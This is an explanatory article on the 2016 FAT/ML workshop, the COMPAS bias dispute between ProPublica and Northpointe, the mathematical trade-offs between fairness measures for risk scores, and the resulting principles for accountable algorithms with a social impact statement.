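# The 2016 FAT/ML Workshop in New York and the Principles for Accountable Algorithms

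## What was the 2016 FAT/ML workshop, and what dispute surrounded it?

FAT/ML was a series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, in which programs work out their rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The third workshop met in New York on 18 November 2016. Its organisers and authors worried that such programs, which were used in hiring, lending, policing and sentencing, might treat some groups worse than others, and that the people affected would be unable to find out why.

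The workshop took place during a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had alleged that the score was biased against Black defendants. The score's maker, Northpointe, and a group of criminologists analysed the same data and rejected the allegation. Some of the workshop's papers addressed the dispute directly. The workshop's website later carried a set of principles for people who build algorithms.

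### From Montreal to New York

The first FAT/ML workshop was a one-day event on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference held that year in Montreal. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, by its two organisers, Hardt and Barocas (2014), presented the workshop as a response to a 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama had called for at the start of the year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas turned the problem into research questions for their own field, asking how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could lose its discriminatory biases and stay accurate, and whether it would still be accurate once the public knew which signals it relied on.

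Mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) is an account of the day by a blogger who sat on the closing panel. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that the "men" saw far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted paper trails, which would let an authority prove that it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. Such a proof covers what lawyers call procedural fairness, as the blogger noted, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm is any good.

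In 2015 the workshop moved to ICML, another of the field's main conferences. According to the published schedule (ICML, 2015), Nick Diakopoulos opened the day with a talk on algorithmic accountability in journalism. Much of the afternoon went to technical work, including a method for building fairness constraints into a classifier and a study of how much accuracy predictive policing loses when its designers correct for discrimination.

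In 2016 the organisers held the workshop in New York alongside two smaller events on data and transparency, instead of at a big machine-learning conference as before. There were now six organisers: Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College, Moritz Hardt of Google, Joshua Kroll of CloudFlare, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah. Their *Call for Papers* (2016) described growing alarm that complex models would reduce the justification for a serious decision to "the algorithm made me do it".

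In their call for papers, the organisers grouped their questions under fairness, accountability and transparency. On fairness, they asked how to define it formally, and whether legal definitions were sufficient or could be translated into code. They wanted definitions of discrimination that went beyond the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", a rule of thumb that treats a hiring procedure as suspect when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. They also asked who decides what counts as fair when a machine optimises for fairness and, unusually for computer scientists, whether making fairness a computational problem might be dangerous.

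Under accountability, the organisers asked for practical ways to test an existing algorithm against a policy and to prove how an algorithm behaves without revealing it. They were also uneasy about companies running automated experiments on their users. Under transparency, they wanted models that people could interpret, and models that would still work when fully public because gaming them would cost too much.

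The submission terms favoured short, early work. Authors had four pages, plus one for references. Review was double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The proceedings were non-archival, so authors could later publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. Submissions closed on 9 September, more than three months after ProPublica published its article on COMPAS on 23 May, which gave researchers time to write a paper on COMPAS for the November workshop.

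Two contributions show some of the workshop's range. *Fairness in Learning* (Morgenstern, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), a slide deck dated 18 November on the workshop's own slide account, dealt with programs that learn by making decisions and observing the results. It assumed that each applicant for, say, a loan has an underlying quality that entitles some to it more than others. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2016), slides from earlier that month, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson summed up the deck's standard of fairness as a rule that the program must never favour a worse applicant over a better one. The other contribution was a poster on rankings. *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman, 2016), a talk at a neighbouring conference that week, referred its audience to the poster for the question of whether a ranking is fair to a protected group.

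### The workshop next door

A sister event, the Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), met for the first time the following day, 19 November. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University organised it. Narayanan explained how the two workshops differed in *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. FAT/ML looked for techniques that developers could use to make their systems fairer and more accountable, while DAT studied systems already in operation, typically "from the outside", such as online advertising, Uber and predictive policing.

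FAT/ML and DAT overlapped in scope. The FAT/ML organisers had also asked for black-box testing, and they especially welcomed papers connected to studies of systems in real-world use. The ad experiment from Montreal would have suited DAT too. The distinction still helps in understanding the COMPAS affair, because ProPublica's study was the kind of outside audit DAT existed for, and much of the academic reply consisted of the formal definitions FAT/ML had asked for.

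DAT's committee accepted 15 papers, more than it had planned, and grouped them into five panels. Authors spoke briefly, and then one or two commenters who had read the papers beforehand led the discussion, according to Princeton CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*. Narayanan had announced Columbia University as the venue but moved the workshop to New York University. He wrote that he had learnt some lessons about finding rooms in the city on a limited budget. The third event of the week was the Data Transparency Lab's conference, which shared many of DAT's aims but was not an academic meeting.

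### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company Northpointe derived the scores from the answers to 137 questions, which came from either the defendant or the criminal record. One question is whether a parent ever went to prison, and another is how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe kept the calculation secret, so defendants could not check how it had arrived at their scores.

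ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes how a COMPAS score affected the sentence of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence if he had never seen the score.

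The article's main evidence was a statistical study, which the reporters described separately in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, since the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release. Then they matched names and dates of birth to court records, a method that produced errors in nearly 4 percent of a sample they checked. They counted a person as reoffending if a new arrest followed within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. They had the full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people.

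Their findings depend on which group each rate is calculated from. The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, here a recorded new offence within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the *false positive rate* is the share who were labelled high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, the *false negative rate* is the share who were labelled low-risk. Among people labelled high-risk, the *positive predictive value* is the share who did reoffend.

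| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

All of these figures come from ProPublica's counts, which treated every score of 5 or more as high-risk. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had been labeled high-risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who was later arrested again, was far more common among white defendants. ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending were held equal.

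### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique and, in a web summary titled *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It cited the figures in the bottom row of the table, arguing that a high-risk label meant about the same thing in either group because roughly six in ten people who received it went on to reoffend. The company called the uneven errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. By this reasoning, if more people in one group reoffend, an unbiased score will put a larger share of that group above the high-risk cutoff. Since no score separates people perfectly, a larger share of those in the group who would not have reoffended will also end up above it.

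In September 2016, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used ProPublica's data to check whether a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in every group, a property now often called test fairness, or calibration within groups. The likelihoods were roughly the same. Among defendants rated low, police rearrested 29 percent of the white and 35 percent of the Black defendants. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high ones. Knowing a person's race did not significantly improve the prediction once score, age and sex were known.

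The match was less close for violent offences. Among people with a high violence score, 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for violence, though the difference by race was again not significant in the regression. This gap runs against ProPublica's thesis, because Black defendants had a higher recorded risk than white defendants with the same label.

Their other objections varied in quality. They objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as high-risk, the false positive rates were 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. Both rates fell, and the ratio between them grew. They also objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation and parole, not for people awaiting trial, which is a fair point but applies at least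 as much to Broward County as to the reporters. They had a stronger objection to one of ProPublica's side findings, that a high score distinguished reoffenders from others less well among Black defendants. ProPublica had drawn this conclusion from a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of over 10,000 people. The three added that they were not endorsing COMPAS, or the use of any such tool at sentencing.

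ProPublica stood by its findings. It pointed out in its reply to Northpointe that the score had put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group when 51 percent reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants when 39 percent did. The score therefore overpredicted reoffending among Black defendants and underpredicted it among white defendants. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on choosing between the rival error rates.

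Elsewhere in the same reply, the reporters mistakenly wrote that 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified. That figure is the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend but were labelled higher risk, out of all Black defendants who did not reoffend. Of the Black defendants labelled higher risk, 37 percent did not reoffend, compared with 41 percent of the white defendants given that label. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also stated that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows that 59 percent of these white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. The reporters had relied on a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a high score raises the odds of reoffending above a group's starting odds. The odds rose more for white defendants, but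 from a lower start. The share of labelled defendants who did not reoffend is easy to confuse with the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled, and much of the public dispute consisted of each side quoting one against the other.

There was little dispute over the main numbers. Flores and colleagues, working with a somewhat smaller sample, got false positive rates of 42 and 22 percent, close to ProPublica's. The disagreement was over which measure should count as fairness. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how well a high-risk label predicts reoffending, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting that label anyway.

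By the time the workshop met, people following the argument had begun to suspect that no score could satisfy both camps. Mayson gave an example of two groups with different base rates. A score forecasts reoffending for 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, and is equally accurate for each, yet it flags 25 percent of the first group's non-reoffenders and only 11 percent of the second's. Papers at FAT/ML answered whether this was a quirk of the example or a mathematical necessity. Mayson also raised a difficulty that no choice of measure removes. Nobody can observe who commits a new crime, so both camps had counted arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing.

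## What did the workshop's papers show about fair risk scores?

If two groups have different base rates, a risk score that makes mistakes cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and an equally reliable high-risk label in both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University reduced the argument to one line of algebra in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a short paper from the month before the workshop.

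### One formula for both camps

Chouldechova started from test fairness, the condition that Flores and his co-authors had checked, which comes from educational and psychological testing. In symbols, where Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, S is the score and R is the group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = white), for every score s

She plotted recorded reoffending against each of the ten COMPAS scores and found that COMPAS came close to meeting this condition. She then split the scale at a cutoff, as ProPublica had done, which puts every defendant in one of four cells.

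| | Low-risk label | High-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | True negative | False positive |
| Reoffended | False negative | True positive |

Take a group of N people in which a share p reoffend, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The group has pN reoffenders. A share FNR of them get a low-risk label, which leaves pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. Of all the high-risk labels, a share PPV are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Multiplying the true positives by that ratio gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend. N cancels, and the result is Chouldechova's formula:

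FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the group's odds of reoffending. If a score has the same predictive value and false negative rate for two groups, the other two factors are equal, so any difference in the odds produces a proportional difference in the false positive rate. The only exception is a score that never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, 51 percent of one group and 39 percent of the other reoffend, the same rates as in Broward County. In both groups, 60 percent of high-risk labels are correct, and 40 percent of reoffenders get a low-risk label.

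| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 306 | 234 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 204 | 156 |
| Non-reoffenders | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% |

The first group has a higher false positive rate because it has more labels altogether, and so more wrong ones, and fewer non-reoffenders. If both groups must have a false positive rate of 25.6 percent and the predictive value stays at 60 percent, the first group can have only about 125 wrong labels and therefore about 188 correct ones. Its false negative rate then rises from 40 to 63 percent.

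The same holds for the real figures. Chouldechova calculated the same base rates and error rates from ProPublica's data as ProPublica had. With those base rates and false negative rates and ProPublica's predictive values, the formula gives false positive rates of 44 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The counted rates were 45 and 23 percent, and the difference is due to rounding. The measures that ProPublica and Northpointe described are different terms in the same equation.

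A test-fair score with a cutoff can have different predictive values for two groups, although Chouldechova wrote that test fairness implies equal ones. Suppose that in both groups 55 percent of people with medium scores and 75 percent of people with high scores reoffend, so the score is test-fair, and that the cutoff flags both medium and high scores. If half of one group's flagged members have high scores, 65 percent of its flagged members reoffend. If only a quarter of the other group's do, the figure is 60 percent. This may be part of why the predictive values in Broward County were 63 and 59 percent. The paper's formula therefore proves the conflict for labels with equal predictive value, but test fairness itself needs a separate argument.

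### A theorem without a cutoff

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had already made that argument in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, working at the same time as Chouldechova and independently of her. They treated the score as a probability and used no cutoff. Their first condition is a slightly stricter form of her calibration within groups. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent must reoffend. Their other two conditions replace equal error rates with equal average scores. The average for non-reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and the average for reoffenders must also be the same in both groups.

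They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the recorded facts about each person determine with certainty whether that person will reoffend.

If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. If the average score is x among non-reoffenders and y among reoffenders, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), where p/(1 − p) is the odds of reoffending. If two groups have the same x and y but different odds, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, and an average score of 0.6 for reoffenders in both groups, non-reoffenders would average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

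The theorem covers any method of scoring, including a judge's estimates. It assumes the scorer already knows the true reoffending rate for every combination of recorded facts, so collecting more cases of the same kind can't remove the conflict. Better facts about each person could reduce it, but only by bringing predictions closer to certainty. The problem also arises outside the courts, and Kleinberg and colleagues also considered medical tests for conditions that are much more common in one group than in another.

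Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one condition over the others, though they called calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool. Without it, the same score means something different for defendants of different races, which gives a judge a reason to treat them differently by race. Their case for equal averages is that non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The theorem is troubling because both arguments are reasonable.

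### How large the conflict is

A second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that, in principle, the conflict remains even if the three conditions need to hold only approximately. A score can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How near depends on a function that shrinks to zero along with the permitted error, so the theorem's statement alone gives no figure for a real court.

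In the example, Chouldechova's formula gives a 16-point gap between the two groups' false positive rates at the Broward base rates of 51 and 39 percent. If the base rates were 41 and 39 percent, the false positive rates would be 27.8 and 25.6 percent, a gap that few people would have noticed. At the Broward base rates, raising the predictive value in the first group from 60 to 65 percent would reduce the gap to 8 points. To close it completely while the false negative rates stayed equal, a high-risk label would have to be right 71 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

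So compromises exist, and the impossibility of perfect equality is no excuse for ignoring a large gap. But compromises have drawbacks. A court can't get from 60 to 65 percent just by raising the cutoff for the first group, because a higher cutoff also removes the label from some people who do reoffend.

The actual gap in Broward County was 22 points. The difference in base rates accounts for much of it, since that difference alone produces a 16-point gap in the example. The rest is associated with the difference in false negative rates, which the example leaves out.

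### From errors to penalties

An error rate is not yet a harm. Chouldechova connected the two with a simple model in which everyone with a low-risk label gets one penalty and everyone with a high-risk label gets a heavier one. "Penalty" here includes bail. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then

(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants)

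Among people who do reoffend, the second bracket becomes the false negative rate of white defendants minus that of Black defendants. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, then at the Broward rates Black non-reoffenders would get an average of 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders, and Black reoffenders 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. The group with the higher base rate generally gets the heavier average penalty among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, even though the score is test-fair. Chouldechova called this disparate impact, meaning unintended and disproportionate harm to one group.

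The model also applies to the dispute over ProPublica's cutoff. Under the stricter cutoff that Flores and his co-authors tried, the false positive rates are 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The difference in average sentence between Black and white non-reoffenders falls to about 1.1 months, but a Black non-reoffender becomes nearly three times as likely as a white one to get the heavier penalty. Whether the stricter cutoff is fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is judged by the difference or the ratio. The difference seems the better guide to the total harm, and the ratio to how unevenly it falls.

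Chouldechova found considerable differences in false positive rates between Black and white defendants even among people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious class of crime, who had similar numbers of prior offences. She was testing whether the gap came from defendants with serious charges and long records, whom any sensible tool would rate higher. False positive rates rose with the number of prior offences for both races. She did not control for age, but ProPublica did in a regression that also showed higher scores for Black defendants.

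The misdemeanour result matters for policy because low-level defendants are the ones whose label might decide whether they go to jail at all. It also means equalising overall error rates may not be enough, because two groups can have the same overall rate but different rates among people with, say, no prior offences. Someone therefore has to decide how finely to divide the groups before comparing them.

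The model applies only where a high-risk label makes things worse for the defendant. American federal courts use another tool, the PCRA, to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high-risk label there can bring help. A false negative is then the more worrying mistake, because someone who needed help doesn't get it. This is a good reason to doubt that one measure of fairness could suit every use of the same score. Chouldechova thought some uses justify equalizing error rates even if that sacrifices test fairness, and wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". She didn't want courts to give up on data, though, and cited a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals.

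### Taking race out of the data

The algebra works for any outcome, but the base rates used here are arrest rates, which, as Mayson had pointed out, may partly reflect policing. If Black and white defendants committed new crimes equally often but police caught Black defendants more often, the theorem would no longer imply a conflict for actual crimes. A score calibrated to arrests would then be biased against Black defendants. The Broward records can't be used to determine how much policing affected the arrest rates.

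Lum and Johndrow pointed out in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, dated 27 October 2016, that police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although health officials estimate that Black and white people use drugs at about the same rate. A program trained on arrest records will learn this difference in policing. Lum and Johndrow therefore define a prediction as fair only if it is statistically independent of race, so that the predictions for Black and white defendants have the same distribution.

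Deleting the race column does not achieve this, because other columns, such as the number of prior offences, carry information about race. Lum and Johndrow adjusted those columns. In simplified form, they replaced each person's value with a rank within that person's own race, then converted the rank into the value at the same rank among all defendants. A Black defendant with more prior offences than 70 percent of Black defendants would get the number that exceeds 70 percent of all defendants. This keeps the order of people within each race and removes the difference between the races. Because combinations of columns could still reveal race, the procedure adjusts the columns one at a time, each for race and for the columns already adjusted.

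They tried this on ProPublica's data with six variables: age, sex and four counts of juvenile and adult offences. They predicted rearrest with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Trained on the original variables without race, it gave Black defendants far more predictions above a 50 percent chance of rearrest. After the adjustment, the two distributions of predictions were nearly identical.

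The accuracy was surprising. Lum and Johndrow measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.71 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it, while Northpointe had reported 0.70 for COMPAS. With six variables, the forest therefore did about as well as a commercial questionnaire, although it had the advantage of being trained on Broward County's own records.

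Lum and Johndrow concluded that they had removed race with minimal loss of accuracy. But they measured accuracy against rearrest records, which they themselves distrusted, so an AUC of 0.72 doesn't show how well the adjusted forest predicts crime.

Their definition also gives up test fairness as measured by arrests. Suppose 450 people in each group of the earlier example get a high-risk label, and 270 of them reoffend in both groups, so the high-risk label is equally reliable. Among the 550 people with a low-risk label, 240 reoffend in the first group and 120 in the second, so the low-risk label is much less reliable in the first group. Even a perfect predictor would violate their definition whenever base rates differ.

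That tradeoff is acceptable if the recorded difference comes from policing, and hard to defend if it doesn't. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gave an example of the second case. If men reoffend more often than women, labelling equal shares of both as high-risk could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend. Lum and Johndrow's evidence on drug arrests strongly supports their approach to drug offences, but other crimes would need separate evidence.

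### Never favouring the worse applicant

In their workshop talk, Morgenstern and colleagues compared individuals rather than group averages. In their model, one applicant from each of several groups arrives every day, and a program picks one of them, perhaps for a loan. The program gets data on how good the choice was only for the applicant it picked. If its initial estimate of a group's applicants is too low, it can end up never picking them and so never getting the data that would correct the estimate.

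The standard remedy is to experiment, which sometimes means choosing an applicant about whom little is known over one who is better. Morgenstern and colleagues ruled this out by defining fairness to require that an applicant of higher expected quality always have at least as high a chance of selection as one of lower quality. The program must, with high probability, meet this condition in every round. It therefore has to give two applicants the same chance until it is confident that one is better.

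Caution makes learning slower. Regret measures the slowdown as the total shortfall compared with always picking the best applicant. With k groups and T days, and no other information about the applicants, an unrestricted program can hold regret to roughly √(kT), while a fair one has roughly √(k³T), about k times as much. When the program also has facts about each applicant, fairness adds a moderate amount of regret if quality is a weighted sum of those facts. If quality depends on several yes-or-no facts all being true, the minimum regret can double with each fact added.

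A later paper from the same team, *Better Fair Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, dropped the unrealistic assumption that one person from each group turns up and exactly one gets chosen. Its programs keep a range of plausible quality for each applicant. Applicants whose ranges overlap, directly or through a chain of other applicants' ranges, get the same chance of being chosen. Joseph and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that the rule assumes an accurate measure of quality exists and is not guaranteed to correct for past inequities or biased data.

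This is a serious limitation for a score like COMPAS. If "quality" means a low chance of rearrest, the rule carries over any bias in the arrests. The rule also doesn't limit the gap in error rates between groups. A judge who released defendants strictly in order of their true risk would satisfy the rule but would usually still detain a larger share of the non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. The rule does protect a person from losing out to someone less qualified, which none of the conditions on group averages can guarantee.

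### Proving that a program is fair

Another workshop paper, *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016), dealt with how to check a program against a definition of fairness once somebody has chosen one. It drew on program verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically whether code meets a specification. The paper showed how to write several fairness questions as specifications, and described an automated technique for proving or disproving that a decision-making program meets them. A specification might require, for example, that the program select women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men.

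This answered the organisers' request for ways to test an algorithm against a policy, and a proof can cover cases that a sample of past decisions misses. But Albarghouthi and colleagues proved fairness with respect to a model of the population, a mathematical description of the people the program will assess and their characteristics. If the model has the wrong base rates, or takes them from arrest records, a correct proof can still certify an unfair program.

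## What do the principles ask of people who build algorithms?

Under the principles on the FAT/ML website, people who build an algorithm should take responsibility for what it does, explain its decisions, keep track of its errors, let outsiders examine it and avoid unjust effects. The principles come with an outline of a *social impact statement*, in which builders set out how they will do these things. Both are voluntary.

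### Seven principles become five

The principles came from a seminar, not from the workshop. The seminar met from 17 to 22 July 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre for computer science meetings in Germany. Its web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016), lists 39 participants, mainly computer scientists, who wanted to work out a research agenda for the responsible use of data. All 13 people who wrote the principles attended, including Barocas, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, three of the six organisers of that year's FAT/ML workshop.

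The seminar's report, *Data, Responsibly* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016), contains an early version with seven principles: auditability, error and uncertainty, explainability, fairness, human experimentation, privacy and responsibility. For the website, the authors dropped privacy and human experimentation because other documents covered them well, but still encouraged builders to consider both. They renamed "error and uncertainty" as "accuracy", kept the wording of the five remaining principles and added the social impact statement.

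Some people at the seminar already doubted how much a list of principles could do. In a short talk, Wolfgang Nejdl of Leibniz University Hannover argued that five principles could serve as general guidelines for using big data but could not constrain anyone effectively, because the applications were too diverse and their aims too often conflicted. A working group on structural bias, which included Barocas and another of the 13 authors, Michael Hay, kept returning to whether an algorithm's operator should correct for biased data, since the correction might introduce the operator's own bias. The group recognised that it was repeating old arguments about affirmative action. The principles leave fairness undefined, which is unsurprising after that discussion.

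Nicholas Diakopoulos of the University of Maryland and Sorelle Friedler presented the five principles in MIT Technology Review on 17 November, the day before the workshop (Diakopoulos and Friedler, *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, 2016). The website version is undated, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), dates it to 24 November, six days after the workshop.

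### What each principle requires

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) starts from the premise that people design algorithms and the data behind them. A human is therefore always ultimately responsible for decisions an algorithm makes or informs, and "the algorithm did it" is no excuse, even if the program learned its rules from data. The workshop's organisers had warned of almost the same excuse in their call for papers.

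"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" defines accountability as an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions and to mitigate any harm they cause. The duty to mitigate matters because a company could otherwise explain exactly how it scored people wrongly and then change nothing.

*Responsibility* means giving people outside the organisation a way to seek redress, and putting someone inside it in charge of fixing problems promptly. Diakopoulos and Friedler wrote in their article that this was "not a statement about legal responsibility". Meeting the principle could be as simple as giving a member of the technical team the power and resources to change the system, and publishing that person's contact details.

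Under the *explainability* principle, builders must be able to explain an algorithm's decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms to users and anyone else with a stake in the outcome. Diakopoulos and Friedler used risk scores as an example. Defendants and lawyers who understood a score could challenge apparent mistakes and faulty data, but Northpointe's secrecy about how it calculated the score made that difficult. Diakopoulos and Friedler also did not accept that using a neural network, a type of program whose inner workings are hard to follow, makes a meaningful explanation impossible.

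The *accuracy* principle requires builders to identify, log and describe the sources of error in the algorithm and its data, so that they know what to expect, how bad the worst case could be and how to limit the damage. It sets no minimum level of accuracy, so a score no more accurate than a coin toss could meet it if its makers were open about that. The name is slightly misleading, and the Dagstuhl name, "error and uncertainty", was better.

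*Auditability* means that interested outsiders can probe and criticise the system. To do this, they need detailed documentation, an API (an interface through which other programs can send queries) and terms of use that allow testing. Without such terms, a company can forbid the automated queries that many outside audits depend on. Where public access would expose proprietary information, Diakopoulos and Friedler suggested using private auditors, as in accounting.

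The *Fairness* principle forbids "discriminatory or unjust impacts when comparing across different demographics", such as race and sex. Diakopoulos and Friedler were more specific in their magazine article, where they called for evaluating every algorithm that makes decisions about individuals and publishing both the results and the criteria.

### The social impact statement

Builders write the statement around the five principles and revisit it at least three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. They publish it at launch so that the public knows what effects to expect. The outline gives questions that every statement should answer and steps for getting started. The main ones are:

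| Principle | Questions | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible if users come to harm? How do people report a problem and get redress? Who can order changes at each stage? | Name a person responsible for social impact. Publish contact details. Plan for unintended consequences and for the system's retirement. |
| Explainability | Who are the users and stakeholders? How much of the algorithm and its data sources can the builders disclose? | Plan how to explain decisions. Let people see the data held on them and get it changed. Describe the training data. Consider a model that people can interpret directly. |
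| Accuracy | Where do errors come from? How confident are the outputs? What is a realistic worst case? | Check a random sample of the data by hand and publish its error rate. Test how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs. |
| Auditability | Can the public audit the system, or does sensitive information call for a designated third party? How can audits avoid opening the way to manipulation? | Provide an API. Share training data where an audit needs it. Allow research audits in the terms of service. |
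| Fairness | Which groups might the system help or hurt? What could errors do to each group? | Talk to people who know the social setting. Use an algorithm designed with fairness in mind. Calculate error rates by group. |

Rohde's *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, compared the principles with two other sets of guidelines. She thought the statement was the document's particular strength because its concrete steps avoided the vagueness of most such lists. It would also let the public judge a system's risks without seeing all its code and data. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) recommends the questions to companies as a starting point for assessing themselves.

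These judgements are about how usable the outline looks, and evidence that people have used it is harder to find. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists the document but has no use cases for it. That is weak evidence of neglect, since the catalogue depends on users to submit use cases.

### An illustration: a court risk score

Suppose a county wants a score from 1 to 10 to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A team builds it from a questionnaire and criminal records, much like COMPAS. The statement described here is invented to illustrate what the outline would require.

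The team would first name a responsible person, perhaps its director, with the power to change or withdraw the score. That person's contact details would appear on every score report. The principles require only a "timely" remedy, but a defendant in jail needs an answer within days, so a useful statement would include a deadline.

Each defendant would get a plain-language list of the answers and record entries behind the score. If the list included a burglary someone else committed, the defendant's lawyer could report it. Staff would check the court file, correct the record, recalculate the score and send the new one to the judge, who would otherwise still have the old one.

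The team would also describe its training data, including the county and years it came from and why it was collected. It would have to say that the data recorded arrests, not crimes. Before using the data, the team would check a random sample by hand against court files. If 20 out of 500 records were wrong, it would publish an error rate of 4 percent. ProPublica did this kind of check on its own matching of names to records.

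To test sensitivity, the team could add one prior offence to each person's record and count how many people moved from a low-risk to a high-risk label. If many did, someone could lose their freedom because of a single clerical error, and the team would have to plan for that. The team would also tell judges how uncertain the score was. "About six in ten people with this label were arrested again within two years" is more informative than "high-risk".

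Outside researchers would get an interface where they could submit invented defendants and receive scores. Diakopoulos (2016), in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had proposed a law that would let the public test government algorithms in roughly this way. He suggested, for example, submitting two records that differed only in race. That test would reveal nothing about a score like COMPAS, whose questionnaire does not include race, so auditors would also need records of real defendants' scores and later arrests. Because these records are sensitive, the team might give them to a designated auditor instead of publishing them.

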